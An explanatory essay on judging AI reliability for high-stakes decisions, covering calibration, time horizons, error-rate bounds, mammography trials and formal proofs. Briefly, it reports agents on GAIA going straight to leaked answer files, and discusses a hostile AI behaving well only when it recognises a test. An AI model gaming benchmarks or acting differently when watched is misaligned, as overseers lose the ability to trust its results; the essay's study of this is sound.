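Say a program makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them 90% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70% but gets only 16 right (40%), so the gap is 0.3. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the error from 1 so that higher scores are better, which gives this program a score of 0.88.

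Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters pair every success with every failure and count the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence ÷ (successes × failures)

A score of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The program above had 70 successes and 30 failures, which makes 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. If a tie counts as half, as is usual, the program scores 0.79.

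A system can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. A program that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 because a doctor can't tell from its confidence which fifth of its diagnoses to question. Another program might state 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but a hospital could catch all of them by flagging every diagnosis below 97% confidence.

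Discrimination therefore matters more for abstention (declining to answer or passing the case to a person). Abstaining on low-confidence cases makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the system is wrong more often on those cases.

Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. They count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, average the squared gap between confidence and result, and subtract that average from 1. A program that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time scores 0.84, though it gives no warning about any particular case. The highest predictability score on Princeton's leaderboard is also 0.84. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that users will get a warning before a mistake, and anyone who plans to use confidence as a warning should check discrimination separately.

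### How bad the failures are

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Accuracy does not measure this difference.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. Severity is 0.25 for a minor breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the worst. The score covers only damage done during a task, not broader worries about an AI system's goals.

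Safety is kept out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that does the worst kind of damage in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor breach in 4%. A hospital choosing between them would need to see a record of each agent's breaches.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

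Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

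The team ran each agent five times on every task, switching off the deliberate randomness in the model's output where the developer allowed it. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In one test they injected faults such as timeouts into about a fifth of tool calls, and in another they changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether agents had broken any rules.

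Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Results vary considerably between the separate measures. Calibration has clearly improved. Early models were often sure of wrong answers, while recent ones, especially Claude models, state confidence much closer to their actual success rate. Safety has improved too, and the newest models break far fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most models also handle tool failures well.

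Consistency and discrimination have improved much less. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always pick the same one. Several models still lose accuracy on GAIA when someone rewords the question. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stalled or got worse. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard is right 80% of the time, yet it scores 0.54 for discrimination, which is close to chance. Its users could estimate fairly well how often it is wrong, but they would have very little idea which answers were wrong.

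The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs some care, because the two have different scales. Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a very weak agent has a high reliability score, which leaves less room for improvement. The four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. More capable models tend to be more reliable, but the gains are uneven, and a buyer can't infer them from an accuracy score.

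The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge:

- Neither benchmark covers medicine or law, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample.
- The team tried only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and another might give different results.
- Switching off randomness may make agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use.
- The tests cover everyday variation and accidental faults, and leave out deliberate attacks.

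Faults in the benchmarks can also distort the results. Calibration improved when the team removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. The team also found that agents working on GAIA could find the answers in an accessible file or on public websites, which the agents went straight to. They blocked these routes before producing the final results.

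Models released since May 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, are not among the fifteen, so the scores don't show how reliable the best current models are.

### Whether high accuracy would be enough

One objection to testing reliability separately from accuracy is that these tests might stop mattering if systems become accurate enough. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time without being overconfident.

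Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it. When accuracy is less than perfect, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues would drop the issue only if an agent were between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate on high-stakes work that it does alone. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

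They admit that they could be wrong. They calculate that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they expect progress to slow down, with the step from 90% to 99% about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

The first part of their reply is sound. The second is a forecast, and forecasts of slow progress in AI have often been wrong. But even if an agent scored 99.9%, that score would cover only the cases tested and the way the requests were worded. It would not measure robustness, which is whether the agent would do as well on other cases.

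### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, combines capability and reliability in one measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, and the model usually works several times faster.

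METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length, then finds the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

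METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It added tasks that would take people far longer for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

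METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the new tests of AI systems that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore limited evidence of how well a model makes judgements that can't be checked against a known answer.

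A 50% horizon doesn't show whether a model fails like Agent A or like Agent B. METR examined this for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, the first two groups score 1, so its outcome consistency across all these tasks would be at least 0.67. That makes GPT-5 closer to Agent A, though someone would still have to work out which tasks it could do.

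Anyone making a high-stakes judgement would probably want a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't report. Measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa estimated that it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Errors in the tasks would also matter far more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

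Estimating a model's 99% horizon from METR's existing curve is unsafe. On that curve, the log odds of success fall linearly as the log of task length rises. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1 to 4 and makes the task five times shorter. A 99% success rate means odds of 99, or about 4^3.3, so the task must be about 5^3.3, or roughly 200, times shorter than 20 hours. The 99% horizon would be about six minutes.

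That figure shows how much less a model might offer someone who needs near-certainty, but it is unreliable. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long, hard tasks affect its shape for short, easy ones. Even the 50% figures are rough. Kwa notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

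Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On this work, the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, whereas METR's estimates were already long enough in May that it added its warning about 16 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in practice.

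The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas OpenAI's come from the middle of real projects, where much depends on what colleagues already know. OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An employer deciding what to delegate to an agent would learn more from these two success rates than from any single time horizon.

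### Cases unlike the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on. It can lower a system's accuracy even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose a program is right about 95% of common skin conditions and 60% of rare ones. If 10% of the test cases are rare, it scores 91.5%. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare conditions, it would be right only 77.5% of the time. If its confidence scores stay the same, it will also have become overconfident.

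The kinds of cases can change as well as their proportions, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Rabanser and colleagues consider their rewordings and format changes only a first step towards testing for this. They recommend varying the test conditions more widely and repeating the tests regularly, because a system can get worse unnoticed as the world around it changes.

Some test scores are poor evidence even before conditions change. Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. When they removed inputs that the questions depended on, such as images, the models often still gave the right answer. Trivial changes to the wording could also flip an answer, and some models produced convincing but flawed explanations.

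When a model answers a question about a medical scan correctly without seeing the scan, that isn't always a fault. The patient's age and symptoms may make one diagnosis much more likely than the others, and a good doctor might guess it too. But the model may also have used clues in the wording of the options, or the question may have been in its training data. In each case, a high score on such questions is not evidence that the model can read a scan. This matters most when a scan shows something the written notes don't suggest, because guessing from the notes would then give the wrong answer.

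Before a hospital relies on a program, it can run the same check on its own cases by withholding the scan and seeing whether the program abstains or still gives a confident diagnosis.

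## How the stakes set the error rate that must be shown

A hospital that wants a program to abstain when its confidence is low has to decide how low is too low. A doctor who can either act on the program's answer or ask a colleague needs a similar threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how burdensome it would be to ask.

### The threshold for relying on one output

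Suppose that an answer has probability *p* of being right, and that acting on a wrong one causes a loss *L*. The alternative is to refer the case to a person at a cost *r*, which includes the person's time, any harm from the delay, and the mistakes the person can be expected to make. Relying on the answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. That is less than *r* when

*p* > 1 − *r*/*L*

If *r* is 50 and *L* is 100,000, the answer must be more than 99.95% likely to be right, which allows fewer than one mistake in 2,000 such cases. If a mistake cost only 500, anything above 90% would be enough.

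The person's mistakes can cost more than their time. Suppose the 50 consists of 30 for a specialist's time and an average of 20 per case for mistakes, with the specialist wrong in one case in 5,000. If the specialist were wrong in one case in 100 instead, mistakes would cost an average of 1,000 per case, *r* would be 1,030, and the threshold would drop to just under 99%. A hospital that has never measured its specialists' error rate therefore can't work out how good the program has to be.

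The loss also depends on which mistake the program makes. Wrongly telling a patient she has no tumour might cause a loss of 100,000, while wrongly sending her for another scan might cause a loss of 500. The same doctor should want 99.95% confidence before accepting an all-clear, but only 90% before accepting a recommendation to scan again.

*L* is the hardest number to supply because people disagree about how large a loss to assign to a death or a wrongful conviction. The formula doesn't settle that disagreement, and someone who thinks the loss is ten times larger will tolerate only a tenth as many mistakes. Some philosophers similarly argue, without assigning numbers to losses, that a belief needs better evidence when more depends on it.

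### Chow's rule for abstention

C. K. Chow worked out the same trade-off in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and abstaining has a cost of *c*, which equals *r*/*L*, the program should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and abstain in between. When *c* is 0.2, the program answers if either answer has a probability above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. When *c* is 0.0005, it abstains if the probability of yes is between 0.05% and 99.95%.

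*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of abstaining, *r*, that can vary from case to case. For example, *r* is higher for a heart tracing that arrives at 3 a.m., when the nearest cardiologist is an hour away, than for the same tracing at noon.

To interpret the accuracy of a program that can abstain, readers also need to know its coverage, the share of cases it answers. A program that is right on 99.99% of the cases it answers, but answers only one in ten, leaves the other nine, probably the harder ones, to people. Developers can also misread why such a program improved. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that much of the apparent gain from training language models to abstain comes from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

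*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the program is badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it reports are wrong. Suppose a program reports 99.97% confidence on each of 10,000 scans. The hospital relies on the program for all of them and expects three mistakes. If the program is right only 99.5% of the time, it makes 50 mistakes, which cost 5 million at the prices above. Referring every scan to a specialist would have cost 500,000.

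If the program's discrimination is good, the hospital can correct for this by raising the threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases from unfamiliar ones, where the program had little or no training data. A higher threshold may not help with unfamiliar cases, because the program may be very confident about them, and the hospital then needs a separate check for novelty.

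To correct the threshold, the hospital has to find out how often the program is wrong when it reports 99.97% confidence. A few hundred cases are too few to tell whether it is right 99.97% or 99.5% of the time.

### How many cases a low error rate takes

Suppose a program gets all of *n* independent cases right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate. A program with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting every case right.

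In the 1990s, some surgeons reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) points out that a surgeon who has seen neither in *n* patients may still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*, and recommends the formula for any *n* above 30.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes | Cases needed with one mistake |
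|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 2,000 (the 99.95% threshold) | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The program's error rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A program with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, a program would need an error rate of about 1 in 285,000.

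Developers can accidentally invalidate the bound. Suppose a team runs 30,000 cases, finds a mistake, patches the program and starts again. If the patches leave the error rate at 1 in 10,000, the team still has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that stays valid no matter how often developers check the results or when they stop testing. It covers a narrower risk, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. That suits a developer who can fix or plan for the kinds already found. But the bound doesn't cover severity, and an unseen kind of failure might be worse than any already found.

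Safety tests of language models are usually far too small to rule out rare harms. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still comply with about one such request in 175. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such tests are still good evidence about common harms. In a comparison between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 results without harm multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. In a comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%, they multiply those odds by only 1.3.

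For rare harms, Kaur proposes more probing tests rather than longer ones. Suppose a skilled attacker could get harmful output from an unsafe model nine times in ten, but from a safe one only one time in ten. One failed attack would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produced no harmful output. Similarly, testers in medicine can look for the scans most likely to cause a program to make mistakes. The two success rates are hard to know, and Kaur made up the ones here for illustration.

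A 95% upper limit on the error rate is higher than the best estimate, so using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. After 3,000 cases without an error, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Using that limit in the reliance formula gives an expected cost of 100 per case, twice the cost of referral. But someone who began with no view about the error rate would now estimate it at about 1 in 3,000, which gives an expected cost of 33 and favours relying on the program. The estimate is the right number for choosing the option that costs less on average, though a regulator who wants to keep bad programs out has reason to insist on the limit.

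### Why testing fell short in aviation

Aviation authorities commonly ask that a critical system on an airliner have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing can't show that software meets such a standard.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough, because each remaining bug is rarer than the last. For one program whose bugs researchers had recorded,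 Butler and Finelli projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a period without failures. If software has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, its chance of running for another *t* hours is

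*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. A tester would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap left by testing. One source is the developer's record, but even if all five of a company's earlier systems met the standard, the same kind of reasoning gives the sixth only an 86% chance of meeting it. Another is mathematical proof, which covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings that may not match the real world. This is a particular problem for judgements, since nobody can formally describe what a tumour looks like on every scan. They concluded that combining all these sources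 supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one anywhere near a billion hours.

Most high-stakes judgements need a far less strict standard than that. Doctors and judges make mistakes in far more than one case in a billion, and a program can be worth using at error rates that a few thousand test cases would reveal. Butler and Finelli also noted an exception that fits many AI systems. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but if a system handled one a day and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test would take 1.3 years instead of a million. A program that reads scans can likewise be tested on years of stored images in days.

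The tester still has to know the right answer to each case, and for AI judgements, cases with known outcomes are scarce. Butler and Finelli thought that finding the right answer would often take longer than running the case. For example, a hospital may have to wait two years to see if a patient develops cancer before it knows whether a scan that looked clear really was.

### Changed models, unfamiliar cases and shared errors

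The 3/*n* bound assumes that the program stays the same, that the test cases resemble future ones, and that the cases are independent of each other. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

Transpara is a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for breast cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, in which radiologists had found 737 cancers without AI. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of those cancers, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. But 11 cancers that scored 10 with the older version scored lower with the newer one. Among another 200 cancers, found only after a negative screening result, 23 moved up to 10 and 24 moved down from it.

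An update can therefore be better overall and still miss cases that the previous version caught. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there's no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. Test results apply only to the version tested. A hospital can rerun its stored cases on each new version, as Larsen and colleagues did, provided it keeps those cases secret from the developer.

Google's mammography program had trouble with unfamiliar cases in Britain's National Health Service. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on 115,973 women's mammograms from 2015 and 2016, where it found more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it on new patients' mammograms at 12 London sites in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. With a threshold set on the old data, it would have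 recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After the change, the program still ranked mammograms by risk about as well as before, but its threshold was no longer right. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. High recall rates are easy to spot in that time. If the shift had instead made the program miss cancers, the recall rate would have fallen, which might have looked like good news, and the missed cancers could have taken years to appear.

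Errors that every copy of a system shares weaken the calculation by making a test look bigger than it is and by undermining second opinions. Ten copies of a program that each read the same 3,000 scans do not produce 30,000 independent results, and one program that answers a hundred rewordings of 300 questions doesn't either. If two programs are each wrong on 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on one case in 10,000. If half of each program's mistakes are shared, both will be wrong on one case in 200.

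Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli describe, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely to fail on an input where another has failed. Language models trained on much the same text probably have more in common than those 27 programs did.

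A faulty update to a widely used program could make every hospital that uses it start missing the same type of tumour at once, just as a flaw in a single AI judge hearing every case in a country could affect all those cases. The average error rate might still look acceptable, even though all the harm falls on patients with that type of tumour.

The calculation also assumes that errors are accidental. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that might be working against its users. Suppose a treatment would help half of a hospital's patients and harm the other half, and the hospital lets the AI choose which half to treat. Each patient helped counts as 1 and each patient harmed as −1. If the AI can tell the patients apart, it scores an average of 0.5 per patient if it is well-meaning and −0.5 if it is hostile. Treating nobody scores 0. If nothing limits how much the AI's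 information can reveal about who will benefit, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. A clean test record gives little reassurance, because a hostile AI that could recognise a test would behave well during it.

### No worse than a person, or below a fixed ceiling

A regulator with reliable figures still needs a standard to judge them by. One option is Volokh's, which requires the system to do at least as well as the average person who now does the job. The other is a fixed limit on the rate of harm, regardless of how well people do.

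The main argument for the human standard comes from Volokh, who points out that rejecting an interpreting system that makes fewer mistakes than human interpreters leaves people worse off. Littlewood and Strigini were very sceptical about claims of high reliability, but they accepted this argument for robotic surgery because they thought surgery was failure-prone enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk. Testers can also often show that a system meets the human standard using a feasible number of cases, because human error rates in hard judgements tend to be a few percent or more.

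Average human performance may be poor, and a system that only matches it would not protect people well. The standard can also slip over time. If regulators allow each new system to make up to 20% more errors than the one it replaces, to leave room for statistical uncertainty, three replacements in a row could raise the error rate by 73%. Regulators can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original human performance, if a record of it exists.

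A ceiling on a system's failure rate takes account of how often people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini explain aviation's ceiling of one failure in a billion hours this way. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The figure was not derived from how often human pilots crash. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats the acceptable failure rate as a moral and political decision that experts and the public should make openly. A regulator would then certify a system only if the upper limit on its failure rate, not the best estimate, is no higher than the agreed figure.

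The main objection to a ceiling on the error rate is that it can exclude a system that would have saved lives. How serious this is depends on what happens if the system is rejected. A patient with chest pain needs a diagnosis tonight, so the system should be judged only by whether it is wrong less often than the alternative. But an army that can't identify a target with enough confidence can hold its fire. A targeting program is therefore not acceptable just because it mistakes civilians for fighters no more often than soldiers do, since both may be too unreliable to justify the strike.

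The reliance formula compares only the program and the person. When doing nothing is also a real option, the formula needs to be paired with a maximum acceptable error rate. But if someone has to decide, a maximum that people can't meet either is hard to defend, unless the system brings a risk that people don't, such as making the same mistake in every hospital at once.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of a test designed to fit the stakes. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard screening or screening supported by the older of the two Transpara versions that Larsen and colleagues compared, as reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the AI group, one radiologist read each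 mammogram that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a worse reading method would do harm by increasing their number.

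| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. The 12% fall was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes, so the result did not show a reduction.

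Even in a trial of this size, the AI method passed only narrowly. There were only 175 interval cancers, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the two rates had been equal, a confidence interval of the same relative width would have included a rate about 34% higher with AI, and the method would have failed. If two methods were equally good, a trial would need well over three million women to rule out a 5% rise in interval cancers.

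The higher sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret, because screening can find cancers that would never have troubled the patient, and each of these raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The European panel thinks this is not the main explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are a better measure because finding harmless tumours doesn't reduce their number.

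The trial also compared radiologists using the AI, including any tendency they had to rely on its score, with the screening women would otherwise have had. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using the AI cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it. The results justify adoption, at least of this version of the program in screening services like Sweden's.

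The MASAI results don't justify screening without radiologists. At least one radiologist was meant to read every mammogram in the trial, so it provides no evidence about what happens when nobody does. The Norwegian data give some idea of what would happen. With the version of the AI that MASAI used, 95 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found scored below 10. About 10% of all examinations scored 10, and radiologists had found cancer in only one in 19 of those. A service that recalled only women with a score of 10 would have missed those 95 cancers and recalled about one woman in ten. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of MASAI in which the recall rate with AI support was 2.2%.

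A more modest proposal is to leave only the low-scoring mammograms unread. In Norway, 80,136 examinations scored 7 or less, and radiologists had found 32 cancers among them, or one in about 2,500. If reading a mammogram costs 50 and missing a cancer counts as a loss of 100,000, reading these examinations prevents an average loss of 40 each, so leaving them unread would be slightly cheaper. If missing a cancer counts as a loss of 200,000, they are worth reading. A new trial could check the cancer rate by leaving some low-scoring mammograms unread and counting the interval cancers. The health service would still have to decide how large a loss to assign to a missed cancer.

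## Checking an output before acting on it

Error rates describe how a system performs over many cases, but someone about to act on a single output can sometimes check whether that output is right. If they can, they don't need to rely on the system, however often it makes mistakes. Some outputs are much easier to check than others.

### Four kinds of check

| How someone can check the output | Example | What they still rely on |
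|---|---|---|
| By machine proof | A proof that a program cannot crash | The proof checker, and the statement it checked |
| By test | A report that a certain file makes a program crash | The likeness between the test and real use |
| By an expert, at less cost than doing the work | The cases cited in a legal brief | The expert's skill and care |
| Only by later events | An all-clear on a mammogram | The system itself, until the outcome is known |

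One document can require several kinds of checks. In a draft court ruling, a computer can work out whether the claimant missed a deadline, a clerk can look up the cited cases, and a senior judge can assess the argument faster than she could have written it. The effects of the ruling may take years to appear.

Later events are the weakest check on an output because they come after the harm, and sometimes they never come. If a judge follows a program's advice and keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up if released. Unnecessary detentions therefore aren't counted as errors, and the program's record looks better than it should.

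### How a sound check replaces reliance

Suppose a system is right with probability *q*, and a check accepts every right output but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted output is wrong is

(1 − *q*)*f* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If a system is right only one time in ten, but a check lets through just one in a million of its wrong outputs, about one accepted output in 110,000 is wrong. With a system that is right 99% of the time and a reviewer who misses half its mistakes, about one accepted output in 200 is wrong. If the stakes allow one mistake in 2,000, as in the earlier hospital example, only the first system, with its check, is reliable enough.

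The check has to be very good if the system can keep trying. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one in a million bad outputs. If only one attempt in ten million were right, about ten out of every eleven accepted outputs would be wrong. Someone who uses a strong check is relying on the checker rather than the system, so they need evidence that the checker is reliable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

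A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can read, and each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Programs such as Lean and Rocq check these proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing them is one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

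In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why mathematicians can accept it anyway. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does all the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Independently written programs can still share faults, as Knight and Leveson found, but a false proof would pass every version used to check it only if they all shared a flaw.

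Two organisations that support Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organisation and the Mathlib Initiative, announced the day after Alpöge's release that they were confident in the proof, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Neither organisation had to rely on Claude's own claims to assess it.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the same idea to software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (shared code that other programs use). Such work had previously taken experts years. Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

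The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any of them crash it. Fuzzing can never try everything. The number of possible files just under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, and a proof covers all of them at once. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the steps:

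1. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, which are exact statements of what the code should do.
2. It wrote proofs that the compiled code met them, for 239 entry points (places where a test feeds data into a library).
3. Rocq checked the proofs.
4. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

Testers had missed some of those bugs for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

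### Whether the property proved is the one wanted

The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and the Linux operating system. They assume that the program does one thing at a time. Rocq cannot check whether the model matches a real computer, or whether these are the properties users need.

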